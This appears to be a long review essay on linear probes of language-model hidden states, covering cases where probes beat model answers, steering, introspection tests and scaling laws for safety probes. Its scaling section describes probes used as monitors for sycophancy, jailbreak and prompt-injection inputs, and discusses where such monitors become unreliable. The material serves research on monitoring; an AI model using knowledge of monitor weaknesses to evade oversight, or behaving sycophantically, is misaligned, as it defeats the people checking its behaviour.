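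Hidden states also change with position in ordinary text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that in two language models, the number of dimensions needed to describe the hidden states grew steadily as a passage went on. The hidden states for the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current one. Sparse autoencoders, which are commonly used to split hidden states into separate features, assume that features at one position are independent of those at another and that about the same number are active throughout. Lubana and colleagues propose a method that first separates what the earlier context predicts from what is new at each token.

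Changes of this kind could raise or lower all of a probe's scores as a text gets longer, but they don't explain the chakra result well. A shift that affects all answers equally cancels out of the margin, and general questions asked at the same point in the same conversation kept their positive margin.

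## Why can a probe be right when the model's answer is wrong?

A model can give a false answer while a probe on its hidden states picks the true one. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the question "Is Sting a police officer?". The language model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, but a linear probe rates "yes" as 90 per cent likely to be incorrect. In the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed, by contrast, a factuality direction went wrong along with the model's answers.

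Some earlier studies had compared such cases to lying. Liu and colleagues looked at how often they occur, using two models that are now very old. These are the percentages of correct answers for one of them, GPT-J:

| Questions | Model's answer | Linear probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from web searches | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Science exam questions with two options | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
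| True and false claims | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The model and the probe often contradicted each other with high confidence only on the true and false claims. In most other disagreements, at least one of them had low confidence. The average of the two did best on the science questions because each got some questions right that the other got wrong.

The comparison also favoured the probe because the researchers trained it on labelled answers but gave the model no examples. When they fine-tuned the other model, GPT2-XL, on correct answers, it beat the probe on two of the three datasets.

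### Ranking answers the model rarely gives

A model's single most likely answer says little about how it rates the alternatives. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore collect many possible answers to a question, give each a score, and compute

K = share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a linear probe on its hidden state after it has processed the question and a candidate answer. If K is higher with the probe than with any score based on the outputs, they call the difference hidden knowledge. In one real example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name:

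| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

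Two correct and four incorrect candidates make eight pairs. The probe ranks all eight correctly, although the model would usually write "BMW".

The full study covered about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 1,000 sampled answers to each question. K was on average 40 per cent higher with the probe, with increases ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every incorrect one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

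K compares answers to the same question, so a probe can't raise it by recognising easy questions. But the researchers trained only the probe, not the three output-based scores, and a trained combination of output probabilities might have closed part of the gap. The probe also judges a supplied answer, so its success doesn't show that "Volvo Buses" could have been read from the hidden state at the end of the question.

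### Recalling pairs from the prompt

With facts like these, a probe may be picking up what the model memorised in training. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) avoids this by making up new facts for every prompt. Each prompt lists eight pairs, such as "baker: fold" and "sailor: paint", followed by 64 random tokens and a query such as "The task for baker is:". The model's answer is whichever of 25 action words gets the highest score. Because the pairs change with each prompt, a probe cannot predict the answer from the word "baker" alone.

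Of the 16 models tested, 14 made enough mistakes to analyse. When these models were wrong, a linear probe at the end of the query predicted the right word 32 per cent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 per cent for picking one of the eight listed words at random. A further test checked whether the probe was just favouring the most recent word by changing the name in the query and keeping the list the same. The probe's prediction followed the name more often than chance in 15 of the 16 models.

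*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a larger gap in a similar experiment. When the model answered wrongly, a probe on its last layer identified the correct value 74 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for guessing.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed the gap through training, using public snapshots of the Pythia models and a version of the task with six pairs. For Pythia-1.4B, they ran 400 prompts at each of four points:

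| Training step | Wrong answers | Probe right on these | Share | Probe right, and model gave the right word a probability of at least 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 75 | 23% | 11 |
| 8,000 | 321 | 74 | 23% | 10 |
| 32,000 | 306 | 156 | 51% | 22 |
| 143,000 | 272 | 225 | 83% | 78 |

The model made only slightly fewer mistakes by the end, but by then the probe was right on most of them. The researchers chose the best layer separately at each step, which could explain some of the probe's improvement. But a second implementation with a fixed layer gave a similar result, and its probe was right on 95 per cent of the final model's errors.

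Further training can also make an existing probe less accurate. During reinforcement learning on coding tasks, a frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86 to 71 per cent, while probes refitted at each step fell only to 79 per cent.

### What the scores still contain

It is tempting to conclude that the model works out the right word and then loses it on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha explain why this does not follow. Let Z be the correct word, R the final hidden state, S the scores the model computes for the candidate words, and Ẑ the word with the highest score. Then

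H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

The entropy H measures how much uncertainty about Z, the correct word, remains once we know the quantity after the bar. The model computes the scores from the state and the answer from the scores, and neither step can add information about Z. The scores can therefore contain as much information about Z as the state does, but no more. A gap between a probe and the model's answer doesn't show whether the information was lost when the model computed the scores or only when it picked the highest one.

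Their counterexample has two equally common classes. The state equals the correct class, and the scores for class 0 and class 1 are 0 and Z − 2:

| Correct class | State | Score for class 0 | Score for class 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 (right) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 (wrong) |

Class 0 always has the higher score, so the model gets every example of class 1 wrong. A probe on the state classifies every example correctly, but so would a rule that uses only the score for class 1, which is −2 for examples of one class and −1 for examples of the other. The state and the scores each determine the true class. This information is lost when the model picks the higher score, so its answer leaves one bit of uncertainty about the class.

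The example also shows a problem with testing a probe only on a model's errors. Every error here belongs to class 1, so a fake probe that always outputs 1 would be right on all of them. This matters for yes-or-no questions, but much less when there are six possible words.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a real model that behaves almost like the counterexample. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. The conclusion followed in half of the 1,200 cases, but the model answered YES every time. Even so, the difference between its scores for YES and NO separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, and a linear probe reached 0.964.

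When the researchers subtracted a single constant from this difference, the model's accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. They had fitted the constant on problems with other logical structures. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, mostly because it shifted the scores by a similar amount. So most of the information the probe could read was also in the output scores. Some of this information had little to do with logic, since a probe still reached 0.817 when the text contained only the conclusion and no premises.

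Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether the scores also contain the answer in the pairing task. They trained one decoder on Pythia-1.4B's final hidden state and another on its scores for the 25 candidate words. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, the hidden-state decoder was right 14 per cent of the time and the score decoder 18 per cent. The quality of their probabilities, measured by log loss, differed by only 0.007 (95 per cent interval −0.179 to 0.162), so the researchers detected no advantage for the hidden state.

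This is weak evidence that the scores had kept all the information. Neither decoder did clearly better than picking one of the six listed words at random, which would be right 17 per cent of the time. The decoders had only about 20 training examples per word, and the test prompts were worded differently from the training prompts. The comparison also covers only the last step of the computation. In another experiment on the same model, the best layer's probe was 32 percentage points more accurate than the final layer's, so the answer may disappear or become harder to read before the final state.

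In a third task, six models had to track the value of a variable through a Python program. Probes often recovered the right value when the models got it wrong, but they didn't score higher than the model itself for any of the six.

### Pushing the model towards the probe's answer

If the probe is right and the model is wrong, steering towards the probe's answer might correct the mistake. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this whenever the two disagreed. They pushed the hidden state at one layer away from the model's word and towards the probe's, then let the remaining layers run. For comparison, they also pushed towards the true word and in a random direction, with the same strength:

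| Training step (Pythia-1.4B) | Wrong answers | Corrected by pushing towards the true word | Towards the probe's word | In a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

In the fully trained model, using the probe's word corrected 174 of 271 errors (64 per cent), while a random direction corrected 8 per cent. Like the result when Merzouk and colleagues steered response length, this doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction.

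In the table, pushing towards the true word already corrected most errors by step 8,000, so the later improvement during training may have come mainly from the probe choosing the right word more often. The researchers can't confirm this because their saved files don't link the probe's choice to the outcome of each trial.

The paper acknowledges other gaps in its data and code. The code that fitted the probes for a second model family, OLMo-2, is missing from the release, so nobody can check how the layers were chosen. The states and scores from the decoder comparison are not yet public. The paper's opening figures, on coding agents that find the right file but never edit it, come from an internal summary without the underlying records. These gaps don't contradict the Pythia results, but outsiders can't yet reproduce all of those results.

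Steering can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. In Ravulapalli and colleagues' earlier study of eight models, steering raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average, but between 3 and 36 per cent of the answers that had been right became wrong.

A probe can be right when the model's answer is wrong partly because the best direction for reading a property (probing) is often not the best one for changing it (steering). In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The directions ranged from the simple difference between the two classes' average hidden states to a direction adjusted to separate individual examples better. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property, the best direction for steering was closer to the simple difference than the best direction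 for probing was.

They also steered the models towards "unknown" on factual questions. Steering made a model decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often when its wrong answers varied from sample to sample. The steered model rarely gave the correct answer, even on questions it had answered correctly in another sample.

### Syntax in 32 models

The results so far compare each probe with the answers of the model it reads. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with more accurate grammar probes also perform better on grammar, across 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters.

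Researchers trained three kinds of linear probe to recover the grammatical links between words in a sentence, such as the one from a verb to its subject. They then tested the language models on 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs from the BLiMP benchmark. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

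Across models, probe accuracy explained at most about 5 per cent of the variation in test accuracy, and none of the three relationships was statistically significant. When 13 grammatical phenomena were analysed separately, only one showed a significant relationship, the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to. Even that may be a coincidence, because a control probe that predicted how similar words are in meaning, with no information about syntax, also correlated with performance on one of the grammar tests.

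Agarwal and colleagues then checked individual sentences in four difficult test sets to see whether a probe found the link that seemed most relevant, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model passed the test on that sentence. In three of the four sets, the two results differed on about 40 to 60 per cent of sentences for most models.

The probes have to recover structure that the researchers think is relevant, but a model could use other information to choose the right verb, so the study does not show that models ignore syntax. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar et al., 2026) gives the example of "The cats run across the yard", where detecting a plural subject with a probe does not establish why the model chose "run" over "runs". A hidden state can also encode whether another noun in the sentence is singular or plural, which should have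 no effect on the verb.

### Probes and self-reports

A model can also describe its own internal state less accurately than a probe does. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and, without changing the text, added a vector to its hidden states at every word of one sentence. They asked the model which sentence had been altered, and trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the hidden state at the position where the model would reply. Neither had to identify what the vector represented.

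| Point in training | Vector added at | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | Layer 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | Layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | Layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, the model's answers were about as accurate as guessing (11.1 per cent), although a probe could read the location almost perfectly. By the end of training, the model could report most changes at layer 0 but far fewer at layer 6. Poor self-reports in one setting are therefore weak evidence that a model cannot report such changes in general.

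The probe could locate the change 37 per cent of the time even before training, when the weights were random. Attention in an untrained network still carries traces of the added vector to later positions, so a probe can read them even though the network can't use them to answer a question.

The comparison has limits. The vector was four times as large as a typical hidden state, and the researchers chose the layer-0 setting after looking at the results. Each probe was trained on 288 labelled trials, while the model was given no examples. Rubin and colleagues took the model's highest-scoring digit as its answer, so the early gap could partly be a case of Ravulapalli and Chadha's counterexample, with the location already in the digits' scores.

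### From one word to free text

The fact that a probe reads is only one of the influences on the model's next token. Suppose a model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" is +1 when "yes" is correct and −1 when it is not, plus a constant 3 because the model tends to agree. The difference is then 4 or 2, so the model always answers "yes", while a probe that reads the ±1 term is always right. In a real model, the wording of the question and the format of the reply also affect the answer.

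A probe can be right when the model's answer is wrong, even if the whole answer is one word. So if a researcher finds this mismatch in an essay, the essay's length or open-endedness didn't necessarily cause it. The same model might also have given the wrong answer to a one-word question about the same fact.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B write free-text replies to 400 medical messages. The replies flagged only 65 of the 144 emergencies and other hazards, but linear probes on the messages separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Steering at the highest strength corrected 19 of the 79 misses and turned 4 of the 65 correct replies into misses.

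The reported gap of 53 percentage points probably overstates how much information the model failed to use. It is the probe's AUROC minus the share of hazards the model flagged. The share flagged depends on a threshold and the AUROC doesn't, so a model that ranked the cases well but had a high threshold for warning would show a similar gap. The scoring software also counted a reply as a warning only if it contained certain keywords.

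The probe may also have relied partly on where each message came from. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

Villuri and colleagues found it even harder to establish a gap when models wrote their own conclusions instead of judging supplied ones. For a 4-billion-parameter model, a classifier using ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for probes on the hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which can be recognized from the text alone.

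Longer output can also narrow the gap between the model's accuracy and the probe's. When Villuri and colleagues let Qwen3-0.6B reason for up to 2,048 tokens before judging a conclusion, its accuracy rose from 50 to 90 per cent, about the same as the probe's accuracy without any reasoning. Generating the extra text allowed the model to do further computation, so its final answer could draw on more than the hidden states the probe had used.

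## Do probes work better or worse on larger models?

Linear probes mostly do better on larger models when predicting properties of text the model is given. There is much less evidence about text the model has yet to write. Much of the evidence overall comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

In an early study, *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to distinguish true statements from false ones in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained each probe on simple statements about one subject (cities, Spanish words or the sizes of numbers) and tested it on the others. The probes transferred better in the two larger models, where those trained only on comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish words with over 95 per cent accuracy.

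Plots of the hidden states show a possible reason. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite one. A probe fitted on the first kind would therefore label true statements of the second kind false and false ones true. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated along the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract properties, such as truth, while smaller ones represent surface features.

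The probes detected more than how probable the text was. For negated statements about Spanish words, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89, so a probe that detected only probability would do badly on them.

Better transfer in the larger model did not always come with a stronger steering effect on its output. Marks and Tegmark steered false statements towards "true" and scored the effect from 0 (none) to 1 (the model called them true as confidently as it did true statements). A direction fitted on city statements by logistic regression scored 0.13 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the largest one. The difference between average hidden states scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.58 in the largest.

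### A law for model size

Three models from one family, now several generations old, can't establish a trend. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested 20 models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They built six datasets of "minimal pairs", which are pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the same sentence with "Marine Corps" is false.

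They compared two kinds of probe. The last-token probe is an ordinary linear probe on one hidden state. The all-layer probe scores each token with a weighted sum over all layers, smooths these scores along the text and takes the highest smoothed score. They trained both on between 32 and a million labelled texts and measured error as 1 − AUROC, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0.

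For the all-layer probe on true and false statements, with a million labels, the error in the Qwen2.5 family followed

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. At 0.5 billion, the formula gives 0.175, and the measured error was 0.18. At 72 billion it gives 0.059, and the measured error was 0.056. Each doubling of model size lowers the error by about 14 per cent, so halving the error takes a model about 23 times as large.

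The error fell with size for every combination of task, family and probe, but at different rates. These are the results for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5:

| Task | What differs within a pair | Fall in error per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The fact stated | 14% |
| Sycophancy | Whether the user's claim, which the assistant accepts, is true | 25% |
| Policy violation | The rule shown next to the same content | 11% |
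| General harm | The words that make a request harmful | 25% |
| Jailbreak | The same, inside text that urges the model to comply | 13% |
| Prompt injection | The same, inside data such as an email or web page | 12% |

The rate also depended on the model family. On the truth task, the fall per doubling was:

| Family | Range of sizes (billions of parameters) | All-layer probe | Last-token probe |
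|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8–9 | 24% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 | 5–31 | 21% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5–72 | 14% | 18% |
| OLMo 3 | 7–32 | 11% | 18% |
| Ministral 3 | 4–14 | 7% | 4% |

Some of these differences may be noise, because three of the families cover a narrow range or have only two or three sizes. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to two neighbouring Qwen2.5 models at a time, the error rose with size in one of the six pairs.

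Part of the improvement on the truth task probably comes from larger models knowing more facts. That can't easily explain the sycophancy result, because Wu and Wei kept only facts that a 0.5-billion-parameter model had judged correctly, though that model may have guessed some of them correctly by luck.

Replacing the last-token probe with small neural networks made almost no difference on the truth task. With a million labels, the largest network lowered the AUROC by 0.001 on average across 13 models. These results don't suggest that this information takes a form that linear probes can't read in larger models.

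### How many labels a probe needs

With few labels, every probe starts near an error of 0.5. Wu and Wei describe its fall towards the value E(N) with a second formula, in which D is the number of labels:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

The constant B is 3,400 for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5 and the truth task. Take the model sold as "7B", which has 7.62 billion parameters, and 10,000 labels:

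- E(N) = 0.15 × 7.62^(−0.22) = 0.096
- D√N = 10,000 × 2.76 = 27,600
- B / (B + D√N) = 3,400 / 31,000 = 0.11
- E(N, D) = 0.096 + 0.404 × 0.11 = 0.14

This is slightly too optimistic, because the measured error did not fall to 0.15 until about 16,000 labels. Across all seven models and ten label counts, the formula was typically off by 0.03.

The all-layer probe needed fewer labels on larger models, even though it had more weights to fit. To get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, it needed about 8,200 labels on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 240 on the largest, where it had 30 times as many weights. With a million labels, its AUROC was higher than the simpler probe's by 0.08 on the smallest model, but by less than 0.005 on the two largest.

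To test the laws, Wu and Wei fitted them to at least three of the smaller models in a family and predicted the error for the next size up. Of the 72 predictions made with the most labels, 72 per cent were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97 per cent were within 0.05. Across all label counts, only 47 per cent of predictions were within 0.02.

Models of neighbouring sizes often have similar errors, so the fairest comparison is with a guess that the error won't change with size. By a stricter standard, which requires a prediction to be within 25 per cent of the measured error, the size law was right 72 per cent of the time and this guess 49 per cent. The law's advantage was greater across larger gaps in model size. When it was fitted on Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, 68 per cent of its predictions for the two largest models were within 0.02 of the measured error, compared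 with 23 per cent for the guess.

The laws can also help a developer choose between collecting more labels and monitoring a larger model. Suppose the developer wants to reach an error of 0.13 on the truth task with the lowest product of parameters and labels. Wu and Wei's fit to the smaller models predicted that the 7B model would need 14,900 labels and the 14B model 7,230, which gives the 14B model a slightly lower product. The measured product was also lower for the 14B model. Across 45 such choices in which one option had a clearly lower product, the laws correctly predicted which option it was 73 per cent of the time.

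### Text the model has not yet written

None of this tests whether a probe can predict a model's own later output. Wu and Wei supplied every text and fixed every label in advance. Even in the sycophancy task, the assistant's reply is the same in both texts in a pair, and the label depends on what the user said. Most of the texts are short, and Wu and Wei cut each one off at 512 tokens for the all-layer probe.

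The size law also has no minimum error, and when Wu and Wei fitted formulas that allowed for one, the fitted minimum was at or very close to zero. A minimum of zero is reasonable when the text and the facts determine the label, but when sampling helps decide the outcome, it limits how high AUROC can go. If the ceiling is 0.90, the error can't fall below 0.10 however large the model is. If larger models also gave more varied responses, the error could rise with size even if the probes captured the same share of what was predictable.

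A few experiments on future output compare model sizes. Dong and colleagues found that larger models in the same family were easier to predict, but they used nonlinear probes and tested only two targets. In rhyming couplets, the signal at the line break was stronger in larger models. But Lampinen and colleagues' factuality direction reversed more strongly in larger versions of Gemma 3. So as models get larger, a refit probe could improve while a frozen probe becomes less reliable over a long conversation.

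The largest model Wu and Wei tested has 72 billion parameters, so the formula's predicted error of 0.033 for a trillion-parameter model is an extrapolation far beyond the data. They fitted the main laws to base models, while chat models have had further training. This training seems to help on the truth task. The last-token probe had a lower error on the chat version of Qwen2.5 than on the base version at all seven sizes, and its error fell with size at a similar rate.

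### Is it only the width?

Larger models usually have wider hidden states. In Qwen2.5, the hidden state grows from 896 numbers in the smallest model to 8,192 in the largest. A wider hidden state gives a linear probe more numbers to combine, so the probe might improve even if the larger model had learned nothing more about the property.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, consider the extreme case of this objection, a very wide network with random weights. Each unit in such a network computes an arbitrary nonlinear function of the input. With enough units, a weighted sum of their outputs can approximate almost any smooth function of the input, including the property the researcher wants to predict. A sufficiently wide network would therefore pass a linear probing test without being trained.

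They propose also predicting the hidden state from the property. Suppose one number in a hidden state equals the property, and 99 others vary just as much for unrelated reasons. A probe can predict the property perfectly, but the property explains only 1 per cent of the variation in the hidden state. If the property were one of the main things the network represented, it would explain much more.

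Kutluozen and colleagues tried this first on small networks whose input depended on two known numbers, then on DINOv3, an image model. DINOv3 processed computer-drawn scenes in which the researchers knew the position of every person and animal. R² is the share of variation that each prediction explains:

| Network | R² for predicting the property from the features | R² for predicting the features from the property |
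|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small network, trained without the penalty | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Small network, untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 |
| DINOv3, trained | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| DINOv3, untrained | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The ordinary probe could not distinguish trained from untrained small networks, which had 1,024 features here, but the reverse test could. DINOv3 was not wide enough for its random features to match the trained ones. A better-tuned probe raised the untrained model's R² to 0.66, still well below the trained model's.

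Across three DINOv3 models, the probe's R² rose from 0.855 in the smallest to 0.914 in the largest, while the reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. Positions were easier to read from the larger models but accounted for a smaller share of the variation in their activations.

That isn't necessarily a problem for a monitor. A language model's hidden state carries information about many things besides the truth of a statement, so truth may explain little of its variation even if the model relies on it. The reverse test measures how prominent a property is, but doesn't show whether the model uses it. Kutluozen and colleagues studied only vision models and left language models to future work, but *Beyond Decodability* (2026) presents an "encoding probe" that reconstructs the representations of language models.

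Tests on untrained language models show that the objection can matter. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes on number-comparison tasks scored 0.86 to 0.89 before the model was trained. The probes had probably learned a value for each number from its token, without the model comparing anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test in which probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. After the researchers randomised all the layers of Pythia-160M but kept its trained token embeddings, the R² at the last layer was still about 0.38. In such cases, the probe is in effect a classifier of the text, and a text-only baseline might do as well.

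### How much the minimal pairs rule out

Wu and Wei's minimal pairs make it harder for a probe to predict the label from a text's topic or style, because the two texts in each pair share most of their words. By comparison, a classifier that only counted words had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on each of 14 public safety datasets.

The truth task offers more protection, because nothing in the sentence about Bruce Darnell determines which branch of the military he served in. A random function of the words can't supply that fact, however wide the network is. The test also used kinds of fact that were not in the probes' training data, so the probes could not have memorised the answers. The argument about random functions doesn't apply to harmful requests, where the words do determine the label.

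Even a statement's truth can sometimes be predicted from its text alone. Some test statements give a person's first name, as in "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi", and the spelling reveals whether the statement is true. A text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.85 on these statements.

Wu and Wei's comparison across models can't separate the effect of width from that of size. In formulas fitted to predict the all-layer probe's error, width worked about as well as the number of parameters, and slightly better on the truth task alone. The best evidence that width isn't the full explanation is that the last-token probe's error in OLMo 3 7B fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released model, while the model's width stayed the same. The probes were also close to chance at the first layer of every Qwen2.5 model, although that layer is as wide as the later ones.

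Wu and Wei probed 59 models, all of them trained, and did not use random-label control tasks like those of Hewitt and Liang. Probing an untrained network would test Kutluozen and colleagues' objection more directly than control tasks would, because it would show how much a probe can decode from a model that has learned nothing.

### Grammaticality from 14 million to 14 billion parameters

Probes for grammaticality provide a second test of whether probes transfer better in larger models. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) studied 25 models from five families. Like Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, Li and Kim used the difference between two average hidden states as the probe's direction, in this case the averages for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A wide hidden state is less likely to help by chance with this method, because it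 doesn't search for the combination of hidden-state values that best fits the labels.

The probes were trained on sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested on the 67 BLiMP sets. A probe passed a set if it clearly beat probes trained on shuffled labels. The number of sets passed ranged from 9 in the smallest model, Pythia-14M, to 63 in Qwen3-14B, and was at least 27 in every other model.

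Li and Kim then tested whether probes trained on one grammatical phenomenon worked on others, trying every pair of training and test sets from 40 of the sets. Model size accounted for 59 per cent of the variation between models in how many pairs worked. Excluding pairs from the same phenomenon lowered the success rate by only about 2 percentage points on average, so the direction was not specific to one kind of error.

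To check that the probes were not just detecting improbable sentences, Li and Kim trained some probes on grammatical sentences that were unusually improbable and ungrammatical sentences that were unusually probable. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model.

They also compared the probes with the models' own probabilities. In small models, the probabilities identified the grammatical sentence of a pair more often than the probe did, by up to 13.4 percentage points. This gap shrank as model size increased, and in some larger models the probe was more accurate by up to 6.9 points.

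Part of the trend may come from Li and Kim always probing the last layer. On Wu and Wei's truth task, the last layer was never the best, and using it raised the error much more in small models than in large ones. Switching to the best layer lowered the error by 0.084 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and by 0.018 in the largest. If the same is true of grammar, probing each model at its best layer would narrow the gap between small and large models.

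Probe accuracy also doesn't keep rising with model size on every task. When Ravulapalli and Chadha probed Pythia models for the right word in a list of pairs, accuracy was close to chance at 160 and 410 million parameters. It was much higher in models with 1 billion or more, but about the same across those models.

### Rare facts

An average over many facts can hide a problem with uncommon ones. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how models recall facts such as which instrument a musician plays. For each kind of fact, they estimated one linear map from the hidden state for the subject ("Miles Davis") to the final hidden state, from which the model produces the answer ("trumpet"). They used the map to edit the subject's hidden state and checked whether the model gave a different musician's instrument.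 The success rate of these edits measures how well a linear map describes what the model does.

Success depended strongly on how often the subject and the answer had appeared together in the training data (a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of the count). The researchers found the average count above which the edits worked more than 90 per cent of the time:

| Model | Parameters | Average appearances together |
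|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,447 |

In the OLMo models, kinds of fact that had passed the threshold early in training already had good linear maps, so the amount of exposure mattered more than the stage of training. The smaller OLMo model needed more than twice as much exposure as the larger one to form such maps. This suggests that linear structure extends to rarer facts as models grow, but three models trained on two datasets are too few to establish it.

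A model can also recall facts that have no good linear map. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. Given a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time, but the edits worked only 44 per cent of the time.

This could matter for open-ended text because a long answer or a story can include people and places that were rare in training. A probe developed on well-known facts might fail on facts about them, even when the model gets those facts right. However, Merullo and colleagues' map has a harder task than a truth probe, because it has to produce the right instrument for every musician, whereas a truth probe needs only one direction that separates true statements from false ones. Obeso and colleagues' linear probes detected invented names and citations in long answers fairly well, even though many of the genuine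 ones were presumably also rare in training.

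## What experiment would show whether the relation breaks down?

No published study appears to vary model size and open-endedness together while also measuring the ceiling. Merzouk and colleagues came closest. They estimated a ceiling for Llama-3.1-8B's answers to grade-school maths problems, and also predicted the length of Qwen3-32B's answers to the same problems. The linear probe's error was 72 per cent of the error from the best single guess for Llama and 71 per cent for Qwen. They didn't estimate a ceiling for Qwen, so we can't tell whether the two probes captured the same share of what was predictable.

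An experiment that does all of this at once is still only a proposal, but researchers have already tested most of its parts separately.

### One decision in five forms

Suppose a town can afford either to repair its library or to extend a bus route. Each prompt contains a page of facts about the costs and the people who would benefit, and the probe's target is whether the model recommends the library. The target means the same thing whether the model writes one word or a thousand:

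| Form | Task for the model |
|---|---|
| Yes/no | Say whether the town should repair the library |
| Multiple choice | Choose the library, the buses, a split of the money or a delay |
| One sentence | Recommend a use for the money |
| Essay | Discuss the decision in about 600 words and make a recommendation |
| Many-turn task | Answer ten questions from councillors, one per turn, then submit a recommendation |

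The experiment needs a few thousand such cases on different subjects, some with an obvious answer and some where the options are almost equally good. Recommendations work better than general-knowledge questions because larger models answer most general-knowledge questions correctly, which leaves few errors to predict.

The experiment has to use the same cases whether the model gives a yes/no answer or writes an essay, because probes often fail to transfer between tasks for reasons unrelated to open-endedness. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared truth probes fitted on different tasks. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction, and transfer worked only between probes with similar directions. If the yes/no prompts were about history and the essays about football, a probe fitted on the yes/no prompts and applied to the essays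 without refitting could fail just because the subject changed.

The form of the answer can also change what the model recommends. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) cites evidence that multiple-choice and long-form questions often measure different behaviour, partly because a model can answer a multiple-choice question by picking the least wrong option. A model might recommend the library in 70 per cent of its one-word answers on a case and 40 per cent of its essays, so researchers should score each form's probe against the outcomes in that form.

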